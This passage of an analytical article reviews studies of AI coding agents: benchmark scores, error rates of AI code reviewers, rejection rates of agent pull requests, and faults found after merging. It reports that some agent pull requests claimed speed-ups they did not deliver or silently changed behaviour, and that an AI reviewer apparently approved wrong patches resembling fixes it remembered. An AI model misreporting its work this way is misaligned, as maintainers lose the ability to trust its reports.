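| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

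The top score has since risen a little, to the 49.1% that Franzen reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

The eight models' scores were within 11 points of each other on version 1.1 and are 28 points apart on 2.0. Larger tasks probably account for some of the wider spread, but adding criteria lowers scores even if the work stays the same. If an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each blocking criterion, independently of the others, it meets all of them 60% of the time when there are ten and 49% of the time when there are 14. Adding criteria also widens the gap between two agents that differ slightly on each criterion.

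Many of the new requirements concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means doing what the request doesn't state but a careful programmer would infer from it and the existing code. For example, if someone reports a bug that also exists in a closely related part of the program, an agent that fixes only the reported case has followed the instructions but left the bug in the related part.

TestJack would not penalize the agent for such an omission if most models with accepted patches had made the same one, whereas FrontierCode gives the agent zero if the omission fails a blocking criterion. FrontierCode's approach is closer to a maintainer's view, since a bug doesn't become acceptable just because most contributors miss it. But this approach also depends heavily on the judgement of whoever decides what was obvious.

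That standard may be higher than the one the projects apply. In 80% of version 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition's reviewers often found overlooked cases in the merged code, and in one project an automated audit found a security vulnerability. Some of those merged changes might therefore fail the benchmark. Grading them by the same criteria would provide a human baseline like METR's and show how much of a model's shortfall comes from requirements that human contributors don't meet either.

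### How reliable are the reviewers?

Reviewers also make mistakes, and METR's baseline gives some idea of how often. The maintainers rejected 32% of the changes that their own projects had accepted. They may have disagreed with whoever approved the changes, or the projects' standards may have risen since. They also had no automated checks. METR can't separate these causes. It also can't measure how often two maintainers would agree, because the two from scikit-learn reviewed different patches.

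The maintainers rated the human patches as 90% complete on average, including the ones they rejected. METR takes this as a sign that personal judgement matters most in the final work before a merge. The study doesn't show how often the maintainers accepted faulty code, since METR didn't deliberately include any patches it knew were wrong.

Many teams now have a language model review each patch before a person does. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured how often such reviewers accept wrong patches and reject correct ones. They took 90 patches that agents had written for Django tasks in Verified and that had passed the benchmark's tests. They labelled 35 as correct and 55 as wrong, in most cases because the patch failed the stricter SWE-ABS tests. Three Claude 5.5 models then reviewed every patch at three effort settings. The models could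 read the repository and run code, but had no internet access and could not see the hidden tests. Their instructions were to reject a patch only for a functional fault or an unmet requirement.

| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches caught (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 18 (33%) | 2 (6%) | 4.4¢ |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 29 (53%) | 2 (6%) | 9.5¢ |
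| Opus 5.5, high | 30 (55%) | 2 (6%) | 12.0¢ |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 19 (35%) | 2 (6%) | 2.3¢ |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 22 (40%) | 3 (9%) | 2.7¢ |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 28 (51%) | 3 (9%) | 4.7¢ |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 12 (22%) | 2 (6%) | 0.2¢ |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 20 (36%) | 7 (20%) | 0.4¢ |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 27 (49%) | 4 (11%) | 0.8¢ |

Even the best AI reviewer missed 45% of the wrong patches. These were hard cases because each patch had already passed the benchmark's tests, and an AI reviewer would presumably catch more of the obvious mistakes. But projects rely on review to catch the mistakes that tests miss.

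How much such a reviewer helps depends on how many of the patches it receives are wrong. Shen and colleagues use SWE-ABS's results to estimate that one in six test-passing Django patches is wrong. At that rate, 167 of 1,000 patches would be wrong, and Opus at high effort would catch 91 of them. It would also reject about 48 correct patches, so roughly a third of its rejections would be mistakes. Before review, 83% of the patches would be correct, compared with 91% of those it accepted.

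The reviewers may be better than the table suggests, because some of the "wrong" labels are doubtful. Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 labels and changed 11, but some labels still depended on overly strict tests. They had a model compare each failing test with its issue. It classified the tested behaviour as clearly required by the issue for only six of the 55 wrong patches, as not required for 32, and as unclear for most of the rest. When those 32 are left out, Opus at high effort caught 15 of the remaining 23 (65%), including five of the six clear cases.

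In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the written feedback described the defect that the strict test had exposed. The reviewer may have decided that the issue didn't require that behaviour, or it may have misjudged how serious the fault was. Of the 27 rejections of correct patches, 18 pointed to a real defect that the project's official fix also has. Some of the METR maintainers' objections to merged human patches might have pointed to real defects too, in which case the 32% would include genuine faults as well as differences of opinion.

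When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches a second time at high effort, it gave the same verdict on all of them, but a consistent reviewer can still be wrong. It may also have relied on memory, since it could reproduce many of the official fixes from the issue text alone. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches on issues whose fix it could recall completely, compared with 27% on issues whose fix it could recall only in part. It might have approved patches that resembled the fix it remembered without checking the differences, or the issues it remembered best could have been harder to review.

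The study covers one project and one family of models. Two of its three authors belong to Trust My Bot, which makes an agent harness with a built-in AI reviewer. Claude models did much of the analysis, including checking whether the issues required the tested behaviour, and no person validated that check.

FrontierCode also uses language models for part of its grading, but these error rates don't directly apply to it. Its models answer narrow questions that a maintainer wrote about one task, which should be easier than searching an unfamiliar patch for any possible fault. The task's author also writes a deliberately bad solution designed to pass and a valid alternative that should pass, and tests the criteria on both. An ordinary AI reviewer isn't given such criteria, so it has to work out what the project needs.

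## How often are AI pull requests rejected in real projects?

GitHub's public records show what projects did with the AI pull requests that people actually submitted, whereas METR's maintainers reviewed patches on private copies of their projects, where their verdicts had no consequences. In the main studies of those public records, projects rejected 16% to 46% of closed AI pull requests and 9% to 17% of closed human ones. Closed pull requests include merged ones, and *rejected* means only that a person or an automatic rule closed the pull request without merging it.

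### Finding AI-written pull requests

GitHub doesn't reliably record whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of code, so researchers look for traces that the tools leave. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) searched for traces of five agents. Some traces are in the name of the branch, the separate line of work where a contributor prepares a change.

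| Agent | Trace |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Branch name starting with `codex/` |
| GitHub Copilot | Branch name starting with `copilot/`, plus Copilot's account name |
| Cursor | Branch name starting with `cursor/` |
| Devin | Devin's own account |
| Claude Code | The line "Co-Authored-By: Claude" |

These traces are easy to lose. A developer can rename the branch or delete the co-author line, and code copied from a chat window leaves no trace. Many developers also let an agent record its changes, called commits, directly in the project without a pull request. A pull request contains one or more commits.

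Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched the commits of more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents. For the period that Li and colleagues' data covers, they found Claude Code commits in 7,102 repositories, 79% of which the search for pull requests had missed. But searching commits found only 37 of the 84,704 repositories with Codex pull requests, because projects often combine a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, which erases the agent's name. Searching commits for Claude's account name alone finds only 3.3% of the 850,157 Claude Code commits that a search for several kinds of trace finds.

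A search for pull requests misses the changes that an agent commits directly, and these may differ from the changes in its pull requests. Devin does both. Among changes with a standard label, new features made up 45% of its pull requests but 21% of its direct commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of its pull requests and 46% of its direct commits. A rejection rate for pull requests therefore may not apply to the rest of an agent's work.

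Undetected AI work can also end up in the human comparison group, since researchers usually treat a pull request as human if it shows no sign of AI. If a fifth of the "human" pull requests were AI-written, and were rejected as often as other AI pull requests, the measured gap in rejection rates would be a fifth smaller than the real one.

### The AIDev dataset

Li and colleagues published their collection as a dataset called AIDev, which most later studies use. The first version had 456,535 pull requests. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the later version, which has 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, with a cutoff of August 1, 2025. Only 3.6% of these went to repositories with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. Most studies use this subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories because it also includes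 comments, reviews and histories.

AIDev is a large dataset, but one agent and a few projects dominate it. Codex wrote 87% of the pull requests in the full version and 65% of those in the subset, where Claude Code wrote only 459. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) drew 19,403 candidate pull requests from AIDev for its study, and 39% of them came from one repository, mochilang/mochi. Unless researchers limit the weight of each repository, an average over AIDev can largely reflect practices in one project.

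AIDev covers about seven months ending in mid-2025, so the rejection rates below describe much earlier agents than today's, even in studies that appeared in 2026.

### Four studies, four rejection rates

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) report the lowest rejection rate in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, which did not use AIDev. They found 797 pull requests with "Generated with Claude Code" in the description, dropped the 54 that were still open, and matched 567 of the rest with human pull requests by the same people in the same projects. The projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones.

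About 55% of the merged Claude Code pull requests and 59% of the merged human ones needed no revision, meaning that they contained a single commit. So 46% of all the Claude Code pull requests were merged as submitted, against 53% of all the human ones. Bug fixes were the most common revision to the merged Claude Code pull requests, appearing in 102 of the 214 that were revised. About one in five merged Claude Code pull requests therefore received a bug fix before the merge, and all of these count as successes in a merge rate. Watanabe and colleagues did not classify the human revisions in this way, so there is no comparable human figure.

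The other three rates come from AIDev. Li and colleagues compared each agent with people working in the same popular projects. Peralta and colleagues counted 11,048 closed pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars, 6,774 of them merged. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) reports the highest overall rejection rate, 46.4%, but covers only bug fixes by four of the five agents.

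| Study | Population | Period | Denominator | AI rejected | Human rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | Claude Code, 157 projects with 10 or more stars | Feb–Apr 2025 | 567 closed | 16.2% | 9.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Five agents, 856 projects with 500 or more stars | Dec 2024–June 2025 | 7,122, including open | 21–48%, by agent | 16.1% |
| Peralta and colleagues | Five agents, projects with 500 or more stars | Dec 2024–July 2025 | 11,048 closed | 38.7% | – |
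| Abujadallah and colleagues | Bug fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, projects with over 100 stars | Dec 2024–July 2025 | 3,225 | 46.4% | – |

### Why the rates differ

The 46.4% is high mainly because it leaves out Codex. Abujadallah and colleagues excluded it because they could not establish how much of each fix Codex had contributed. But Codex supplied 4,338 of the 8,106 bug-fix pull requests in AIDev's subset, as *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports, and it did much better than the others. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* gives the outcomes for all 8,106, so subtracting the other four agents leaves an estimate for Codex:

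| Bug-fix pull requests | Merged | Rejected | Rejected, as share of closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agents | about 5,269 | about 2,116 | 29% |
| Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code | 1,728 | 1,497 | 46% |
| Codex (by subtraction) | about 3,541 | about 619 | 15% |

The subtraction is valid only if the 3,225 excludes open pull requests. That seems likely, because the subset has 3,768 bug fixes from those four agents. Counting all 3,768 would lower the 46.4% to 39.7%.

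The gap between Codex and the others doesn't necessarily mean that Codex writes better code, because rejection rates leave out attempts that developers discard before opening a pull request. Copilot opens its pull request before doing the work, so a failed attempt leaves a rejected pull request. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code submit through the account of the developer who started them, and that developer can often discard a bad result before anyone else sees it.

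Open pull requests have a large effect for some agents. Li and colleagues report the merged and rejected shares separately, and the remainder must still have been open:

| Author | Merged | Rejected | Still open | Rejected, as share of closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 7.1% | 17% |
| Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 13.4% | 25% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 27.1% | 29% |
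| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.7% | 50% |
| Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 29.7% | 46% |

Projects had merged 38% of Copilot's pull requests, rejected 32%, and not yet decided on the rest, so counting every unmerged pull request as a failure would overstate the rejection rate. Some of the undecided ones were probably abandoned, and others were new. Russo (2026) notes in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* that the last recorded closure in the later version of AIDev came less than four hours after the newest pull request opened, which left projects little time to decide on the most recent ones.

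Merge rates also vary by type of task. In Li and colleagues' data, projects merged 89% of Codex's documentation changes, compared with 77% of people's, while agents' merge rates fell furthest below people's on features, bug fixes and performance work. *Merged, Not Measured* reports that 57% of closed pull requests for performance fixes were merged. Agents and people also do different mixes of work. In Watanabe and colleagues' sample of merged pull requests, 19% of those from Claude Code added or changed tests, compared with 5% of the human ones.

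Outcomes differ a great deal between projects. Russo measured how long agents' pull requests took to be merged or rejected, and found that about two fifths of the variation was between repositories, even after allowing for the agent, the size and type of the change, and the project's observable features. He then compared agents with people in the same 280 repositories. The variance between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents as for people, and rejections showed the same pattern. So knowing which project received a pull request helps more in predicting the outcome when an agent wrote it than when a person did.

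Comparing agents with people inside the same project avoids part of this problem, but often there is no comparable human pull request. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) looked for a human pull request of similar date and size in the same repository for each of 3,760 AI pull requests, and found none for 2,194 (58%) of them. Carefully matched studies therefore provide little evidence about projects where agents do most of the work.

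### Whose pull request it is

In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) investigated which characteristics best predict whether a pull request is merged. They recorded 64 characteristics of each of 6,618 human and 33,596 AI pull requests, in six groups such as the size of the change, its description, and the discussion around it. They fitted one statistical model to the human pull requests and another to the AI ones, then removed one group of characteristics at a time and measured how much explanatory power each model lost.

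The submitter's characteristics mattered far more than any other group. Removing them reduced the explanatory power of the model for human pull requests by 69% and that of the model for AI pull requests by 76%. Reviews and discussion came second, with reductions of 7% and 5%. The submitter group has six characteristics, including the number of followers and earlier reviews, but the important one is whether the same account submitted and merged the pull request. The same account did both for 58% of merged human pull requests and 78% of merged AI ones.

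That makes sense, because people who can merge their own work know what the project wants and don't need to persuade anyone. But an unmerged pull request has no merger who could match its submitter, so this characteristic may partly record the outcome it is meant to predict. In the model, having the same submitter and merger multiplies the odds of a merge by 5,419 for AI pull requests, which is too large to be a believable effect of reputation. The finding doesn't show that a stranger's patch would have been more likely to be merged under a maintainer's name.

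The 78% probably understates how often people approve the work of their own agents. Copilot and Devin submit through their own accounts, so when a developer starts Copilot and then merges its patch, the submitter and the merger appear in the data as different accounts. This may be why the submitter group did not matter most when Yoshioka and colleagues modelled those two agents separately. The size of the change and its commits mattered most for Copilot, and reviews and discussion mattered most for Devin.

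Many AI pull requests are merged with little evidence that a second person examined the code. Russo found that 58% of merged AI pull requests were merged within six minutes of being opened. Only 40% of AI pull requests, merged or not, received a review or comment from an account other than the author's, and some of those accounts were bots.

The amount of checking also differs between agents. In Peralta and colleagues' sample, reviewers had asked for revisions or changed the code themselves in 29 of 49 merged Copilot pull requests, but in only one of 167 from Codex. Codex's pull requests are merged more often but with much less visible checking, so some of their faults may have gone unnoticed.

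### Reasons for rejection

Three of the research teams read samples of rejected pull requests to find out why projects had closed them. Their categories differ, so the table groups them roughly into faults and other reasons. A fault means the change was wrong, incomplete, badly designed or failing its checks. Other reasons include duplicates, abandonment and lack of interest.

| Sample | Fault in the change | Agent or service broke down | Other visible reason | No clear reason |
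|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues (92) | 4 | – | 28 | 60 |
| Abujadallah and colleagues (306) | 43 | 26 | 86 | 151 |
| Peralta and colleagues (353) | 126 | Not separate | 110 | 117 |

Of the 43 faults in Abujadallah and colleagues' sample, 21 were failed builds or tests and 17 were incorrect fixes. Some of the build and test failures came from problems with the project's own infrastructure. Only one fault was a regression that a reviewer had pointed out. In the 26 breakdowns, the agent stopped responding, produced no usable work or reached a usage limit. A customer would count these as failures, although there was often no patch to judge.

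Abandonment was the most common of the other reasons, with 53 pull requests closed automatically after a period without activity. Another 18 were closed in favor of a different pull request, and eight because the project had solved the problem another way. Only three were explicitly closed as too unimportant to pursue. In Watanabe and colleagues' smaller sample, 11 were closed in favor of another solution, and developers had opened five just to run the automated checks, not to merge them.

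Multiplying these shares by the rejection rates gives a figure closer to an error rate. In Peralta and colleagues' data, about 13% of closed pull requests were rejected because of a visible fault by the agent. If every unexplained rejection were also due to a fault, the figure would be 25%. The same calculation gives 7% to 29% for Abujadallah and colleagues' bug fixes, and 1% to 11% for Watanabe and colleagues' Claude Code pull requests. Even the upper figures are well below the overall rejection rates, but they exclude abandoned and duplicate patches, which can also be faulty.

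The reasons for rejection also change the comparison between agents. In the dataset that Peralta and colleagues sampled, projects rejected 46% of Devin's closed pull requests and 29% of Codex's. But clear failures made up 24% of Devin's rejections and 48% of Codex's. That is 11% of all closed pull requests for Devin and 14% for Codex, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of Devin's apparent disadvantage came from duplicates, inactivity and other workflow issues.

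Researchers don't always agree on why a pull request was rejected. The two people who sorted Abujadallah and colleagues' sample disagreed on 93 of the 306 cases, which a third person then settled. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* also sorted rejected bug fixes from AIDev. It attributes 59 rejections (18%) to failed tests and 50 (15%) to incorrect or incomplete fixes. It lists only 13 (4%) as closed without an explanation, while 49% of Abujadallah and colleagues' sample had no clear reason. The inclusion of Codex could account for some of the difference. One team may also have inferred a reason from a failed test where the other wanted a comment from the project, since a failed test doesn't prove why somebody closed the pull request.

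### How much of the gap is distrust of AI?

Reviewers might also reject AI pull requests that they would accept from a person. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI pull requests. They asked participants how likely they were to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed the automated checks, once for human changes and once for AI changes.

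| Type of change | Likely to accept from a person | Likely to accept from an AI | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% | 12.6 |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% | 18.4 |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% | 18.0 |
| Restructuring with no change in behavior | 52.3% | 19.7% | 32.6 |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% | 10.9 |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% | 0.8 |
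| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.9 |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% | 4.2 |

The gap is largest for restructuring, where the reviewer has to trust the author's claim that nothing else will change. It almost disappears for the riskiest work, because few participants would accept such changes from anyone without an explanation.

Rahman and colleagues treat these gaps as upper bounds on the effect of authorship alone. The question about AI always came second, which may have encouraged contrasting answers, and it asked about additional *human* explanation. It would also be wrong to subtract the gaps from the rejection rates, because a reviewer who asks for an explanation may still merge the patch after getting one. Asking for more explanation can also be sensible rather than prejudiced, because a developer who submits an agent's patch may not have read it, while a reviewer can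 usually assume that a person who restructured code understands it.

Watanabe and colleagues found that only one of 92 rejections was explicitly due to a lack of confidence in AI-generated code, although distrust could also have caused some of the 59 rejections that came without feedback. METR's study is stronger evidence that distrust is not the whole explanation, because its maintainers reviewed patches that were not labeled as human or AI. They still accepted 68% of the human patches but only about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Even if they guessed who wrote some of them, the size of the gap suggests that much of it comes from the code itself.

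Distrust could still lead to rejections by delaying review. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 13% of participants said they now review AI pull requests last, and 65% said a vague, generic AI-written description makes them more likely to postpone or skip a review. A patch that waits long enough may be closed automatically, as happened to 53 of the 306 rejected fixes that Abujadallah and colleagues read. It is then recorded as rejected even if nobody found a fault in it.

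## What goes wrong after AI changes are merged?

Merge rates count every merged pull request as a success, but a merge shows only that somebody accepted the change. Some faults appear months later, when users run the code or other developers build on it, and others go unnoticed. Researchers have looked for these faults by rerunning merged code, counting reverts and follow-up fixes, tracking how long each line of code remains, and scanning the code with automated tools.

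### How much checking a merge involves

Code has received less human review as its volume has grown. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers pull requests at 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. By June 2026, the number of review comments per line had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level on pull requests with traces of AI and to 46% on the others.

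*Merged, Not Measured* follows 1,059 agent and 953 human pull requests through review in five repositories. The pull requests date from the first half of 2025, and almost all the agent ones came from Devin.

| Step | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the author reviewed or commented | 89% | 95% |
| Someone other than the author approved | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, of those approved | 95% | 96% |
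| Merged, of those not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged, of all | 41% | 80% |
| Merged by someone other than the author, of all | 39% | 35% |

Projects merged the human pull requests about twice as often as the agents', but the rates were nearly the same for pull requests that another person had approved. Part of the gap exists because agents got that approval less often. The rest comes from people merging their own work without approval, which Devin can't do because it submits through a bot account. When an unapproved human pull request was merged, the person who wrote it did the merging 88% of the time.

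Approval doesn't always depend on the code. In crewAI, a framework for building agents, Devin proposed deleting two lines that it said duplicated results in the model's prompt. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it after eight days. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

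Developers may merge their own agents' work without review. The owner of wavesurfer.js, an audio library, merged a 19-line Codex fix four minutes after opening the pull request, with no review or comment. The fix was supposed to store a sound's frequency data so that zooming would not recompute it. But the new code never sets the variable it checks, so the program still recomputes the data every time it draws decoded audio.

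### Thirty merged speed-ups, run again

Performance fixes are a good test of merged code because anybody can measure whether a program got faster. *Merged, Not Measured* covers 30 merged fixes, chosen from 216 that had changed at least one test. The fixes had to build with the study's tools and run without a network, database, graphics processor or user interface. Eleven were in Java, seven in Python, six in TypeScript, four in Go and two in Rust.

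For each fix, the researchers built the versions of the software from before and after the change and ran both on the same work at three sizes. The smallest size matched the pull request's own test, and the largest matched the claim in its description or was as large as was practical. Each version ran 12 times at each size, alternating with the other so that a temporary slowdown of the machine would not favor either one. A fix passed if the changed version was at least 5% faster at the largest size, the difference was statistically clear, and the result was compatible with any number the pull request had claimed.

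| Result at the largest size | Fixes |
|---|---|
| Passed | 18 |
| Faster, but by less than claimed | 3 |
| No significant gain of at least 5% | 6 |
| Slower | 3 |

Ten of the 30 pull requests included a specific claim of improvement, and only four of those achieved it. The result can also depend on the amount of data. One fix to java-util, a Java library, replaced a simple search through a list of keys with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range left to search. With 600 keys the new code was 4.8 times as fast, but with the four keys in the pull request's own test it was 9% slower.

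The team also generated tests for the changed lines and compared the outputs of the old and new versions. The outputs differed for 24 of the 30 fixes. In ten of these, the difference was intended or did not matter to anyone calling the code. The other 14 fixes changed the software's behavior in a way that their descriptions did not mention, and in ten of the 14 the new code failed or gave a different answer on inputs that the function was meant to handle:

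- The binary search in java-util misses a key if the keys were added in descending order.
- A rate limiter, which is supposed to block clients that send too many requests, lets a blocked client back in once more than 1,024 clients are active.
- A statistics function can be off by 13% when all the values are very far from zero.
- A component store for 3D applications crashes when a program registers its 32nd type of component.

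None of these inputs appeared in the pull requests' tests. For four of the 30 fixes, those tests failed on the merged code. The project later repaired the fault in java-util. The paper doesn't mention repairs for the other faults.

Even if the team had drawn the 30 fixes at random, nine failures would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 17% to 48%. They chose fixes that were easy to run, which favors small changes whose gains disappear easily, so the 30% failure rate may be too high for performance fixes in general. They also re-ran 23 rejected fixes, and six achieved at least half of the claimed improvement. They selected and measured the rejected fixes by different rules, so the results don't show whether maintainers had picked the better fixes.

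Nobody re-ran human-written fixes in the same way, but people's optimizations also go wrong. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a 2016 study by Selakovic and Pradel in which 16% of 98 JavaScript optimizations made the code slower on at least one JavaScript engine. People are also about as likely as agents to leave out measurements. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 performance pull requests from agents with 1,130 from people. Of those that gave any evidence for the improvement, 51% of the agents' and 52% of the people's included a performance figure.

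### Do flat reversal rates mean that quality held up?

Re-running code can reveal faults that nobody has reported, but doing it for every change takes too much work. Reversals are much easier to count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Output had roughly doubled by April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The share of pull requests that were reversals fell slightly.

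That share measures how much of the company's work undid earlier work. He and colleagues did not link each reversal to the change it reversed, so the share can't be used to work out how many AI changes the company later undid. They report that AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reversals, but this may only mean that people tend to undo changes without AI. Growth in output also lowers the share, because some of each month's reversals undo changes from earlier months, when the company made fewer changes.

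A change is also reversed only if somebody notices a fault and undoes the change instead of repairing it, so the reversal rate can stay flat while faults increase. If 10% of merged changes are faulty and developers reverse one in ten of those, they reverse 1% of all changes. If the faulty share rises to 15% but developers reverse only one in 15 of those, the reversal rate is still 1%. Something like this is plausible at a company where agents make repairs easy. People there were also checking less. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

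He and colleagues estimate that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied a developer's bug-fix pull requests by 2.6 and all pull requests by 1.8. Before the company set its goal, developers averaged 2.9 bug fixes among 21.2 pull requests a month, so the share of fixes would have risen from about 14% to 20%. This is the study's one hint of more repair work, but the extra fixes may have addressed old bugs, and some of the increase may come from AI-written titles, which are easier to recognize as fixes.

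To check whether AI changes caused the extra fixes, He and colleagues looked at what each author did in the seven days after a merge. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository after an AI change than after another change, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. A modest increase in fixes for problems caused by AI changes would be hard to detect, however, because authors opened a bug fix within a week of 45.5% of all merged changes, and most of those fixes probably had nothing to do with the change before them. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, and they don't rule out less visible problems.

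### Follow-up fixes

A more direct method is to check which lines later needed fixing. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked every line that people and agents added to 182 open-source repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. When a later commit changed or deleted a line, they classified the commit's purpose from its message and the files it touched. They compared agents' lines with people's lines in the same repository. In the table, 1.5 means that agents' lines had that outcome at 1.5 times the rate of people's lines.

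| Purpose of the later commit | Agents' rate relative to people's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 1.11 | 0.85–1.45 |
| Any correction | 1.49 | 1.05–2.12 |
| Bug fix | 1.51 | 1.06–2.16 |
| Security fix | 1.20 | 0.82–1.75 |
| Reversal | 1.42 | 0.57–3.54 |

Lines written by agents changed about as often overall as lines written by people, but bug fixes accounted for more of the changes. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed only 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the people's. The data on reversals are inconclusive, since the interval is compatible with projects reversing agents' code anywhere from about half as often as people's to more than three times as often.

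Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a similar result by counting pull requests instead of lines. They counted a later pull request as a fix if it edited the same file within 30 days and they confirmed that it repaired something. *Will It Survive?* (2026) reports that 3.68% of agents' pull requests needed such a fix. Rahman and colleagues, who also study the survival of lines, report that the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's in the same repositories, which would imply a human rate of roughly 2.3%.

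Both rates are far below the share of changes found to be faulty when researchers re-ran merged code, partly because unnoticed faults don't get fixed. Xia and Miller's method also misses repairs that add a missing check on a new line, because the original lines don't change. The 30-day count misses repairs made in another file. Both methods can also count sound code as faulty, because a bug fix may change a sound line next to a faulty one.

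The way commits are classified can create false differences between agents' code and people's code. Rahman and colleagues give an example from their earlier work, in which a program searched commit messages for keywords. The keyword "auth" was meant to find security-related work, but it also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits. Preventive work seemed to make up 30% of the commits that modified agents' code, compared with 19% for people's code, but most of that gap came from the keyword. Xia and Miller checked their own classifier against 100 hand-labelled commits and found very close agreement. But when Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their data, whether agents' code needed more corrections depended on which classifier they used. The 50% increase is therefore the best available estimate, but it remains uncertain.

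Xia and Miller also found more corrections in projects with more agent-written code. When agents' share of a project's code was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was a correction were about 8% higher. The odds rose by about as much for commits by people, so people were doing some of the cleanup. Projects that merged more pull requests without review also tended to change agents' lines sooner, relative to people's lines. These are correlations, and the project characteristics that Xia and Miller measured explain just 6% of the variation between projects.

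### What surviving lines show

Code that goes unchanged for months may seem to have been good. In the main analysis of their earlier study, Rahman and colleagues found that by the end of 2025, at least five months after the merge, later commits had modified 28% of the lines written by agents and 34.5% of those written by people. They have since analyzed the same lines in 88 ways to see how much the result depends on the method.

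Lines written by agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than people's or about as long under nearly every method. The results for Devin depended much more on the statistical method. In comparisons across repositories, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's lines changed sooner than people's when every line counted as independent evidence. But one commit often changes many lines in a repository at once. After allowing for this, only three of the 22 analyses found a difference, no more than randomly shuffled labels would produce. None found a difference when comparing code within the same repository.

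The choice of files can matter even more. About a third of the human lines were in folders for generated code or third-party code copied into the project, compared with under 4% of the agents' lines. Updating such code can replace thousands of lines at once. When every line counted equally, including these folders raised the share of human lines that were modified from 30% to 50%, even though the quality of the code people wrote had not changed.

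Code survival would be a weak sign of quality even if it were measured perfectly. Developers rewrite sound code to add features, and they leave faulty code alone if they don't know about the fault. The rate limiter that lets blocked clients back in would count as a success in a survival study until someone changed it.

### Warnings from automatic tools

Static analysis tools inspect code without running it and flag patterns that often cause trouble, so they don't depend on users noticing a fault. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used them to compare 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that had not. After adoption, static analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, relative to the comparison group. Both increases lasted, while the accompanying jump in output faded after two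 months.

Hao He is the first author of both this study and the study of 802 developers, and the two results don't contradict each other. Warnings and complicated code can build up in a project for a long time before anything breaks badly enough for someone to revert a change. The settings also differ, since the Cursor projects used early versions of the tool and half of them had three or fewer contributors, whereas the company had several hundred engineers and newer models.

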